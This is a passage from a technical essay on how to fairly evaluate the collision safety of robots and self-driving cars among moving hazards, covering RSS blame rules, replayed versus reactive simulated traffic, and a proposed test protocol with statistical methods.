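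If we add a doorway three metres behind the robot, the robot needs 3.25 seconds to reach it, including half a second to get up to speed. The cart covers 6.5 metres in that time, so the robot can escape only if the cart starts more than 3.5 metres away (ignoring the sizes of both and the time it takes to turn into the doorway). If a designer drew the starting gap at random between 3 and 4 metres, every policy would have a collision rate of at least 50%.

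A robot can be at fault for a collision even if it could no longer avoid it just before contact. It may have driven into the corridor with the cart in plain view when it could have waited at the entrance, and once inside, it had no action that would help. A fair judgement therefore has to consider the whole episode, not just the last few seconds.

The answer also depends on what the cart might do. Fraichard assumed that the robot knows the future motion of every object. The 2014 review *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* points out that without assumptions about the obstacles, nobody can guarantee a safe path exists.

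### Passive safety

Passive safety is a weaker standard that the robot can meet. It requires only that the robot be at rest when any collision happens. The earlier 75 cm gap was based on this standard and assumed only a top speed for the obstacle.

The standard makes physical sense because a stationary robot adds no speed of its own to the impact. But it doesn't depend on where the robot stops. A robot that stops directly in front of a cyclist satisfies passive safety even if the bicycle hits it a moment later. The stopped car in Ma and colleagues' intersection test would also pass.

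### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the company Mobileye, is the best-known attempt to define when a self-driving car is to blame for a collision. Its example is a car on a highway with other cars on every side. The car cannot ensure that none of them will hit it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot. The paper therefore replaces the goal of never being in a collision with the goal of never causing one.

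The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model expresses the legal duty of care mathematically. Under its rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others haven't given it. It must also be careful where visibility is limited and avoid any accident it can without causing another.

The first rule gives a minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

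$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the worst case within stated limits, in which the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$. The rear car keeps accelerating at up to $a$ until it responds, then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

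Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, $a$ at 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ at 5 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ at 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then about 29 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead, its stopping distance is 5 metres shorter and the rear car may hit it. Under RSS the front car is responsible, because it braked harder than $b_{\max}$.

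So the rear car is safe only if the driver in front brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$ and doesn't reverse. A higher $b_{\max}$ covers more of what real drivers do, but it makes cars keep further apart. If it were infinite, every car would have to treat the one in front as stationary, which in this example means a gap of 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS as a set of obligations and permissions, says the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Changing $b_{\max}$ can therefore change the number of blameworthy collisions in a test without any car driving differently. A car following at 31 metres keeps a proper distance if $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s², but is too close if it is 10 m/s², which requires 34 metres.

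These assumptions allow a proof that no cars collide if every car on a road with parallel lanes responds as RSS requires. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check the part about cars travelling one behind another.

The proof also addresses a problem with the safety index, which could require a robot to brake for one person and speed up for another. RSS places the basic duty on the car behind and doesn't require the car in front to accelerate out of its way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that such a requirement could contradict the duty to brake for a third car further ahead. The proof therefore depends partly on how RSS assigns blame, and its guarantee doesn't cover collisions that other drivers cause by breaking the rules.

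### Excusing avoidable collisions

Critics of blame-based scoring object that a car can follow the rules and still have a collision that a careful driver would have avoided. The RSS paper gives an example in which a car in the next lane drifts towards the tested car. The tested car meets its basic duty, which is to make no sideways movement towards the other car. The other car keeps drifting until they collide, although the tested car could have braked or moved over.

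Under the paper's fifth rule, when another driver fails to respond properly, the tested car must take a legal evasive manoeuvre if one exists. The manoeuvre must work on the assumption that the other car keeps its present acceleration and, if it comes to rest, stays there. It must also stay within set limits on braking and steering, and must not break the car's duties to anyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend these restrictions by arguing that a duty to prevent every accident might force cars to drive extremely slowly all the time.

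This is a good reply for someone writing rules for public roads, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Under RSS, the duty to evade begins only once the situation is dangerous. A careful driver who saw the other car weaving ten seconds earlier would have dropped back, but RSS doesn't require that. An agent that never anticipates could therefore have no blameworthy collisions, even though anticipation is the skill that tests with moving hazards are supposed to measure.

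Driving benchmarks often use a simpler rule. One version counts the tested car as at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits anything, or if its side is involved while it is in an intersection or straddling lanes. This rule can assign fault wrongly. It counts a car as at fault for hitting someone who has just swerved in front of it, even if it had no time to react, but not for braking for no reason and causing the driver behind to hit it.

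### Zero violations by standing still

Rules that assign blame also make it easier for a robot to get a perfect score by doing nothing. If a cart hits a robot that never moves from the door, a raw count still includes the collision. Under passive safety, that robot can't commit a violation, because collisions count against it only if it is moving when they happen.

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves, though no one intended it to. This happens when the planner predicts each person's path separately from the robot's. The area where each person might be grows with every second predicted, and in a dense crowd these areas soon cover the floor. Better predictions don't necessarily help, because there may be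 no gap until people make room for the robot.

The remedy is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, assuming they will all try to avoid each other. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Their robot had to cross six metres of floor among customers whose movements were unscripted. The team put a sun hat on the robot to make it easier to notice, and completed 488 runs over about three months.

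In tests by Trautman and colleagues, an advanced planner that didn't expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. Expecting no help from people therefore made the robot less safe as well as less useful. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner based on the dynamic window method, which allows only speeds from which the robot can stop before hitting anything it detects, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. A human operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot in every run, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably influenced the crowd.

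But a robot that relies on cooperation can appear safe only because other people avoid it. The museum guide robots Rhino, Minerva and Robox used the dynamic window method, which treats every moving object as stationary, and a fourth, Rackham, used a different method that does the same. Fraichard notes that they had no noticeable collision problems and suggests that this was only because visitors kept out of their way. He writes that collisions could have happened among blind people. He had no experiment to prove this, but Yao and colleagues' robots, which were trained among considerate pedestrians, behaved as he would have expected when people stopped avoiding them. Rules for assigning blame don't reveal this reliance on other people either, because they don't assess the collisions that other people prevented.

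An overly cautious planner can also win when a benchmark scores progress. In a dense lane-change test by Hagedorn and colleagues, a planner that only follows the car ahead got the top score, 53 out of 100, while CaRL, a learned planner, scored 29. The researchers report that rule-based planners did better because they did not make the lane changes the test was meant to assess.

A safety score therefore has to appear beside task success. Suppose one robot never leaves the door in 1,000 episodes, while another safely reaches the dock 900 times, collides 5 times and otherwise runs out of time. The first robot has fewer collisions, but it completed no tasks.

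### Replayed and reactive traffic

In driving simulators, the other cars' behaviour largely determines who causes a collision. *Towards learning-based planning* describes how nuPlan can make these cars repeat their recorded paths or respond to the tested car. Replay is realistic only while the tested car behaves roughly as the recorded car did. If the tested car brakes earlier, the replayed car behind will drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

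In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car takes a feasible path that differs from the recording, for example by turning another way, shifting sideways or changing speed. When the surrounding cars replayed their recorded paths, at least one of them collided with the tested car in 83% of scenarios. The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce conflict, so this is not the rate in ordinary tests.

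Zhang and colleagues counted the collisions for which a surrounding car was at fault. Replayed traffic caused 0.98 of these per scenario, and the best of six learned traffic models caused 0.14. The surrounding drivers could therefore have avoided most of these collisions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are solvable, but the tested car followed a fixed path throughout, so the comparison doesn't show whether that car could have avoided the collisions too.

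Even the best learned drivers caused about one collision in every seven scenarios when the tested car was independent. They did far better when the same model also controlled the tested car. For one model, SMART, the rate fell from 0.14 collisions per scenario to 0.01. A traffic model that looks safe when it controls all the traffic may therefore run into a car that it doesn't control.

Hagedorn and colleagues compare how the same planners score with replayed traffic, with nuPlan's standard IDM drivers and with the learned SMART drivers. The table gives some of these scores, out of 100. Those with replayed traffic come from earlier papers.

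| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM drivers | SMART drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed (follows rules) | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO (imitation with added rules) | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 93 | 90 |

When the traffic reacted to the tested car instead of replaying a recording, scores rose for only 3 of the 14 entries in the full comparison. This suggests that replayed cars don't often ruin a good planner's score by driving into it. One likely reason is that most planners stay close enough to the recording in ordinary scenarios to avoid such collisions. Another is that nuPlan sets a scenario's score to zero only for collisions that are the tested car's fault, so a replayed car that hits it from behind may barely lower the score.

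The recorded human path scored 14 points lower in the reactive test, although the driving was the same. In that test, the other cars depart from their recorded paths while the human's path stays fixed, so now the tested car can't respond to them. Such a drop isn't evidence that the human drove badly.

The planners that imitate humans also lost points. *CaRL* attributes this to training in traffic that never reacted. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) supports that explanation by comparing two versions of a planner called Plan-R1 in the same scenarios. The version trained by imitation scored 85.5 with replayed cars and 81.0 with IDM drivers. The version trained by reinforcement learning fell only from 88.9 to 87.7. PDM-Closed's score also hardly changed, falling from 92.8 to 92.1.

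Hagedorn and colleagues mainly criticize IDM drivers for hiding mistakes by yielding early, while Peng and colleagues describe them as forcing their way through junctions without regard to the tested car. Both descriptions can be true, because an IDM driver responds to a car ahead in its own lane but ignores one crossing from the side. The same traffic can therefore hide a mistake in one place and cause a collision in another. Peng and colleagues ran Diffusion Planner through a set of hard scenarios and found a collision rate of 1.53% with replayed traffic, 2.33% with IDM drivers and 1.45% with their own learned drivers. Hagedorn and colleagues found that in some kinds of scenario a planner's score rose by as much as 12% when they replaced IDM drivers with SMART, and they attribute many low scores to the IDM traffic instead of the planner.

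More realistic traffic would reduce these errors, but it is hard to show that simulated traffic is realistic enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict one policy's accident rate accurately but not another's. If the second policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not include their confusion, because the first policy never caused it.

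### Finding out which episodes were survivable

Much of this dispute is about facts that a tester could establish, namely whether the tested agent could have avoided each collision by acting differently from the same start. Two calculations can help answer this.

One way to check whether the agent could have avoided the collision is to rerun the episode with a reference policy in control. If the reference policy avoids the collision, it was avoidable. If the reference policy fails, a better one might still have succeeded. Trautman and colleagues used human remote control as an upper bound on performance in their cafeteria experiments, and a person could serve as the reference in simulation too.

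A reachability calculation can also show whether a collision was inevitable. It is like the one Wu and colleagues used for verification, but it covers every action available to the robot, not just those its policy would choose. If at some point no collision-free state remains, the collision was inevitable. Approximations that overestimate the set of reachable states may include escape routes that don't exist, so the calculation can miss an inevitable collision, but it won't label an avoidable one as inevitable.

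Suppose the robot collided in 30 of 1,000 episodes. The reference policy avoids a collision in 18 of those 30, and the reachability calculation shows that no policy could have avoided one in 7 others. Then between 18 and 23 of the collisions were avoidable, and the tester can report an avoidable collision rate of 1.8% to 2.3% instead of the raw 3%. If the calculation had shown that 28 of the 30 collisions were unavoidable, the raw rate would mostly reflect the carts' behavior.

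The reference policy should have the same sensors as the tested one and no knowledge of the future. A cart that turns at random may swerve into the robot at the last moment. A policy that knew this in advance could avoid the collision by moving left a second earlier, but the robot's sensors gave no sign of the swerve at that point. A reference policy could also avoid a collision in a single rerun by luck, so the tester should repeat each episode from the same start with different random movements.

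These calculations still depend on the other movers behaving plausibly. In replayed traffic, the recorded human drive shows that a safe path existed from the start of practically every scenario, so nearly every collision counts as avoidable by this test. But the tested car may have had to copy the human closely to avoid a collision. If it brakes early and the replayed car behind hits it, the collision still counts as avoidable, even though a real driver behind would probably have braked.

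## What a fair evaluation should include

Besides working out which collisions a robot could have avoided, a tester has to decide how the hazards move, what each method may know about them, and how many training runs and episodes are enough. Researchers already follow most of the practices below, but in separate fields. Designers of safe reinforcement learning benchmarks report costs over many training runs, roboticists match starting conditions, and crowd-navigation researchers swap one set of pedestrians for another. Combining them in one protocol is a proposal, and the word "proposal" below marks any single item that goes beyond established practice.

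### Changing only the motion

The tester runs one trained policy, without further training, in four conditions with the same room, robot, task and cost rule.

| Condition | What the hazards do | Why include it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | Stay where they would otherwise start moving | Gives the other conditions a baseline | Agarwal's stationary condition |
| Scripted | Follow set paths, some at speeds absent from training | Catches memorised timing | Agarwal's shuttling and circling hazards |
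| Random | Change speed or direction by chance within published limits | Requires room for more than one possible future | The drifting sprinklers of Iceland and colleagues |
| Reactive | Sometimes give way to the robot and sometimes ignore it | Exposes a robot that relies on people moving | The crowds of Yao and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues |

One proposal is to run a single constrained policy through all four conditions. The still condition has to match the moving ones in everything except the hazards' motion. If the cart in episode 37 starts by the left wall and rolls across the room, then in the still version it stays by the left wall throughout. The policy should receive the hazards' velocities in both versions, even though they are all zero in the still one, because otherwise the sensors change along with the motion.

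Moving hazards can make a test easier, as they did for Agarwal's unfiltered arm, so every condition should also include a run with a policy that ignores hazards, to show how dangerous that condition is. A proposed second control is to count how often the hazards hit a robot that never moves.

A policy trained only among still hazards may do badly among moving ones because of its training, even if the method could have learned to avoid them. To tell whether the training or the method is responsible, the tester can train each method twice, once with still hazards and once with a mixture of still and moving ones, and test both policies in all four conditions. The first policy's results measure transfer, and the second's show what the method can learn. This is also a proposal, and it doubles the amount of training.

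### Holding some motion back

A policy trained in varied conditions still needs to be tested in unfamiliar ones. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes randomising the simulator during training as a practical way to prepare a policy for the real world, but one prone to unsafe behaviour. Some of the hazards' speeds, paths and ways of responding should therefore appear only in the final test.

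*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) shows how to keep the sets separate. It uses one set of starting positions to choose between policies and another to audit the choice. It then tests the final policies on two sets not used in either step: the benchmark's 500 standard episodes, which other groups can repeat, and 1,000 newly drawn starting positions.

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) offer a good model for conditions that can vary continuously, such as speed, in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They first train one agent, the guide, to move around safely without a task. The guide then protects a second agent, the student, while it learns the real task. When the student incurs a cost, the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. To prepare the guide for a world that behaves differently, they disturb its actions during training,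 for example by adding random noise.

Each guide was tested in 64 worlds, which combined eight values of the robot's mass with eight values of friction. Both ranged from half to one and a half times the training value. The reported results are each guide's average cost over all 64 worlds, its cost in the worst tenth of them and its cost in the single worst world. The worst tenth is useful because the highest of 64 estimates is likely to be partly due to chance.

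In an arena with one hazard, a guide trained without disturbances averaged a cost of 317 and reached 805 at worst. A guide trained with a fairly high level of noise averaged 0.1 and never exceeded 3.2, within the limit of 5. But in an arena with eight hazards and eight vases, the guide trained without disturbances averaged 89 and reached 537, while one trained with the same level of noise averaged 168 and reached 859. Zubia and colleagues warn that each figure comes from a single batch of guides, so the results can't be used to rank the training settings. They also found that a guide robust in its own task did not always give the student a safe start in the worst worlds.

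Their grid varied the robot's body but not the hazards' motion. A test for moving hazards could keep the same design but instead vary the hazards' speed and how often they turn. A policy trained with carts moving at 1 m/s would then be tested at eight speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, and the results would show at which settings it stops being safe.

The tester should also publish the motion rules and their limits. Iceland and colleagues do this well for their randomly changing sprinklers. The turning speed changes at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a degree per second, rounded to the nearest quarter, and stays within fixed limits. They also state the range of sprinkler sizes and the margins that keep sprinklers away from the start and goal. A reader can use these limits to work out what a cautious robot would have to allow for.

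### Equal information, tuning and episodes

A fair comparison gives every robot the same sensor information, top speed and braking. If one robot receives each hazard's velocity and another has to infer it from successive distance readings, the comparison partly tests the sensors. Access to the simulator matters even more. If a filter can run the simulator one step ahead, the result may reveal which way a randomly moving cart is about to turn, unless the tester gives those trial runs their own random numbers. An evaluation could list methods with such access separately from methods that use only the robot's sensors.

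Methods can also differ in how much time they have to plan. Iceland and colleagues report that the search program with a perfect record among steady sprinklers planned for an average of 39 seconds before it set off, whereas the learned policy chose each action almost instantly. The search program's extra success depended on that planning time.

Tuning every method equally is difficult even for a careful researcher. For each navigation task, Sauer gave an automatic search program 96 hours to find good settings for each method. Each trial trained three agents for 2.5 million steps, a quarter of the length of the final runs. Because some methods train much faster than others, the number of completed trials differed considerably, and two methods were too slow to tune at all. Giving each method the same number of trials would instead have given slow methods more computing time. Reporting both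 the hours and the number of trials at least lets readers see the imbalance. None of the tuning should use the motion reserved for the final test.

Evaluators should then test every method on the same episodes. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes two policies for folding a shirt, which succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both policies always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from another. If one policy had happened to get more of the hard starts, it would have looked much worse for that reason alone. Matching the starting positions also revealed a change in the laboratory. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the lab was reorganised, but failed in all 8 runs from the same positions afterwards.

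For physical robots, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between the compared policies in one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. The designer should write the success criteria in advance, and somebody else should apply them. They recommend this because when three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, two called it a failure and one called it a success.

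In simulation, testers can give every method the same scripted and random hazards by fixing the sequence of random numbers. They can't do this for reactive hazards, such as pedestrians, whose paths depend on what the robot does. Testers can still match where each person starts, how fast they walk and how likely they are to give way.

### What to count

For each condition, the results should include the following figures as counts as well as percentages:

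- The number of test episodes with any violation.
- The number in which the robot finished the task.
- The number in which it finished without a violation, which Agarwal calls safe-success. A robot that stands still can't score well on this.
- The number in which no policy could have avoided a collision.

The last figure is sometimes easy to get. Iceland and colleagues' search program found a safe route in all 1,000 scenarios with steady sprinklers, so none of the learned policy's failures there were inevitable from the start. With drifting sprinklers, no method succeeded every time, so some of those scenarios may have been impossible.

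Training needs its own figures. Ray and colleagues' cost rate counts every unsafe step in training, but it can't distinguish steady behaviour from wild swings. Suppose the limit is 25. An agent that costs 25 per episode throughout training has the same cost rate as one that costs 50 for the first half and nothing for the second. Tomilin and colleagues use a measure that separates them, the cumulative violation:

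$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ training steps, $d$ is the limit, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. The steady agent scores 0 and the other scores 0.5, which means the second agent exceeded the limit by 50% on average. In the easiest CRAX tasks, P3O learned faster on average than the three other constrained methods in the comparison, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on all but one task. A table of final results would show the benefit of faster learning but not the violations during training. The formula divides by the limit, so if the limit is zero, the tester can instead count the training episodes with a violation.

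Severity has at least two parts: how long a violation lasts and how bad it is while it lasts. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring duration with expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. In its example, two agents enter a forbidden zone and incur similar total costs, but one stays inside for up to 8 steps in a row and the other for no more than 3. Total cost does not capture this difference, even though a robot that repeatedly touches a boundary and backs off may be much less dangerous than one that drives through it.

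The measure comes from batches of training episodes:

$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}\,[\text{MCC}_D]$$

For each episode $\tau$ in a batch $D$, the tester finds the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divides it by the episode's length, $l_\tau$. The batch's MCC is the highest of these values, and the EMCC is the average MCC over batches. If both agents in the example ran for 50 steps, their values would be 0.16 and 0.06. Eckel and colleagues calculate the measure separately for each third of training, so that good behaviour later in training doesn't hide dangerous early exploration. They can also average only the highest MCCs, to focus on the worst batches.

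EMCC scores are hard to compare when methods collect data in batches of different sizes. In Eckel and colleagues' test environment, two of the methods collected ten episodes per training round and the other three collected one. If each round counts as a batch, the methods that collected ten will tend to score higher even when the agents behave identically, because EMCC uses the highest value in each batch. Suppose one episode in ten contains an unsafe run that lasts for 20% of the episode, and the others contain none. Batches of one then give an EMCC of 0.02, and batches of ten give 0.13. The tester should use equal batches or report the longest unsafe run in each test episode instead.

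Duration also doesn't measure force. A full-speed collision that ends the episode lasts only one step. The tester should therefore record the speed of each impact or, for a zone, how far the robot went in. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend graded scores like these, which show how close a run came to breaking a rule or how badly it broke it. For a rule about distance, the score is the smallest gap during the episode minus the required gap. If two robots have no violations but one passes people with 40 cm to spare and the other with 1 cm, only the graded score would distinguish them. Iceland and colleagues likewise list near-miss rates among the measures that future comparisons should include.

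### Training runs and test episodes

Running more test episodes can't make up for training too few policies, because a different random seed can produce a very different policy. To measure this effect, Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their eight methods with 20 seeds on each of the eight easiest CRAX tasks. They expressed the half-width of the final score's 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over methods, tasks, reward and cost, the half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. More seeds narrowed the interval only a little further, but the team still used ten for their main results.

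Five seeds is a reasonable minimum, but the number needed depends on the task. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on two of the navigation tasks and about 30% on the three hardest tasks. Using few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

A simple formula shows how seeds and episodes combine. If a tester trains $S$ policies and tests each one on $N$ episodes of its own, the standard error of the average violation rate is roughly

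$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{SN}}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the true violation rate between policies, and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation between episodes for one policy. As an illustration, take a method whose policies violate the constraint in 5% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between policies. For a rate of this size, $\sigma_e$ is about 21 points.

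| Policies | Episodes for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.4 points |

Training five more policies helps more than running 100 times as many episodes. If all the policies face the same layouts, the choice of layouts adds further error that only more layouts will reduce.

Some recent robot studies separate variation between training runs from variation between test episodes. *Mulligan* (2026) reports intervals across five training seeds in simulation, where each policy gets many trials. Its real-world comparisons use the same 50 starting states for every policy. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* states that its intervals cover only uncertainty about the test episodes, for the particular policies that were trained.

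Episodes may also depend on each other. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so a part the robot drops in one job may be in the way in the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends treating the whole run as the unit or allowing for the dependence in the analysis.

### Paired tests and equivalence margins

When two policies face the same episodes, the tester can compare them episode by episode. Suppose each runs 200 episodes, and the first has a violation in 20 and the second in 10. If the two sets of results are treated as unrelated samples, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. But if both policies failed in 8 of the same episodes, probably because those episodes were hard, then only the first failed in 12 episodes and only the second failed in 2. If the policies were equally safe, a split at least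 that uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. This calculation, McNemar's test, ignores every episode in which the two policies had the same outcome.

When episodes fall into groups, as they do by scene in Agarwal's comparison of filters, the tester can apply a permutation test to the group averages. If the filters were equally good, swapping their labels in any one scene would be as likely to raise the overall difference as to lower it. With 13 scenes there are 8,192 ways to assign the labels, and the test computes the fraction that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

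Testing four conditions also increases the chance of a false result. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false result, the chance of at least one is 19%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Agarwal also used, holds the overall risk to 5%. It compares the smallest of the four p-values with 1.25%, the next with 1.67%, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

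A paired test can show that two methods differ, but finding no difference doesn't show that they are the same, because a small test may miss a large difference. To claim that two methods are equally safe, the tester needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, the methods count as equivalent. The interval is 90% because the procedure amounts to two tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% risk of error.

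Agarwal set an equivalence margin of 3 percentage points before running the experiments, and found that the arm's task success with and without the filter was neither significantly different nor equivalent. Many papers would have reported this as "no loss of performance". For violations, a margin of 3 points is usually too wide, because it could treat a method with no violations as equivalent to one with violations in 2% of episodes. The margin has to reflect how much harm a violation does.

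These tests compare particular policies. An evaluation could compare the methods that produced them by resampling both policies and episodes. For each method, a program would draw ten policies at random from the ten available, allowing repeats. It would then draw one set of episodes in the same way and use it for both methods. The program would calculate the difference in violation rates, repeat the process 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

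Resampling can't measure the uncertainty in a zero-violation result, because every resample of violation-free episodes is also violation-free. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends exact or Wilson intervals for success rates near 0 or 1, and these still have a width above zero when no violations are observed.

### A worked example

The results below are invented. Two methods, A and B, each trained ten policies to cross a room, using only fixed hazards. Every policy then ran the same 500 episodes in each condition. The tester had set an equivalence margin of 1 percentage point for violations. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of episodes for A, then B. A hard contact is one at more than 0.5 m/s.

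| Hazards | Any violation | Hard contact | Finished without a violation | Unavoidable collision | Violations, B minus A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0.0 / 2.4 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 97 / 93 | 0.0 | +2.4 (1.3 to 3.5) |
| Scripted, unfamiliar speeds | 4.1 / 4.0 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 91 / 90 | 0.2 | −0.1 (−0.9 to 0.7) |
| Random | 9.5 / 7.0 | 2.0 / 3.1 | 82 / 84 | 1.4 | −2.5 (−6.0 to 1.0) |
| Reactive | 18.0 / 6.5 | 9.4 / 1.1 | 71 / 88 | 0.6 | −11.5 (−15.2 to −7.8) |

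The first row supports the claim that A is safer than B around stationary hazards in this room. A's developers can also report zero violations in 500 layouts, although that result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. The row provides no evidence about safety around carts or people.

In the second row, the interval lies entirely inside the margin, so the developers can claim that A and B are equally safe at these unfamiliar speeds. They can't claim that A's zero-violation result carried over to them, because A had a violation in 4.1% of episodes and a violation was unavoidable in at most 0.2%.

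The third row doesn't show that either method is safer. The interval includes zero, so the difference may be chance, but it also extends well beyond the margin, so the methods can't be called equivalent either. B had fewer violations but more hard contacts. The tester needs more training runs.

The last row supports the claim that B is safer than A among simulated people who respond according to the published rules, although someone who saw only the first row would have chosen A. Unavoidable collisions can't explain A's 18%, and B didn't get its lower rate by staying still, because it also finished more episodes safely. Whether B would be safer among real people depends on how closely they resemble the simulated ones.

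### The smallest acceptable version

Four conditions, ten training runs, two kinds of training and a grid of speeds require too much computation for many research groups. But most of that computation is for training, and the additional tests reuse policies that the researchers have to train anyway.

A minimal evaluation would use five training runs per method and three test conditions, in which hazards stay still, move randomly, or react to the agent. The reactive condition would include some people who never give way. Each policy would face the same 200 episodes in each condition. For two methods, that makes 6,000 test episodes, or 6 million steps at 1,000 steps per episode. The ten training runs would take 5 billion steps at CRAX's training length, so testing would add about 0.1% more steps. With Sauer's shorter runs of 10 million steps, it would add 6%.

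This version omits the grid, the second round of training and the scripted condition, which a robot can sometimes pass by memorising the timing. The tester can rerun each failure with a reference policy instead of calculating reachability. This version still has to keep the matched still condition, the published motion limits, the raw counts and the number of tasks finished without a violation, because nobody can interpret the violation rate without them. It also has to keep a severity figure, which takes no extra work to record in a simulator.

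A test with five runs and 200 episodes will reveal only large differences. It would have shown the weakness of the robots that Yao and colleagues trained among considerate pedestrians, but it wouldn't distinguish between two methods that differ by one percentage point.

Physical tests are harder to run in large numbers. *Physical AI* points out that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials by letting the tester check the results during the experiment and stop once the evidence is strong enough. They use a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated checks, a safeguard that is missing when a tester stops an ordinary test as soon as the result looks good. *Physical AI* cites a sequential test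 that needed up to 32% fewer trials than other methods of the same accuracy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which carry more information per trial than a pass or a fail.

A group that can't run even the minimum evaluation can still publish a result from fixed hazards, as long as it states that condition. "No violations in 200 episodes with stationary obstacles" is accurate and useful, but the group would need to test the other two conditions to claim "safe navigation".
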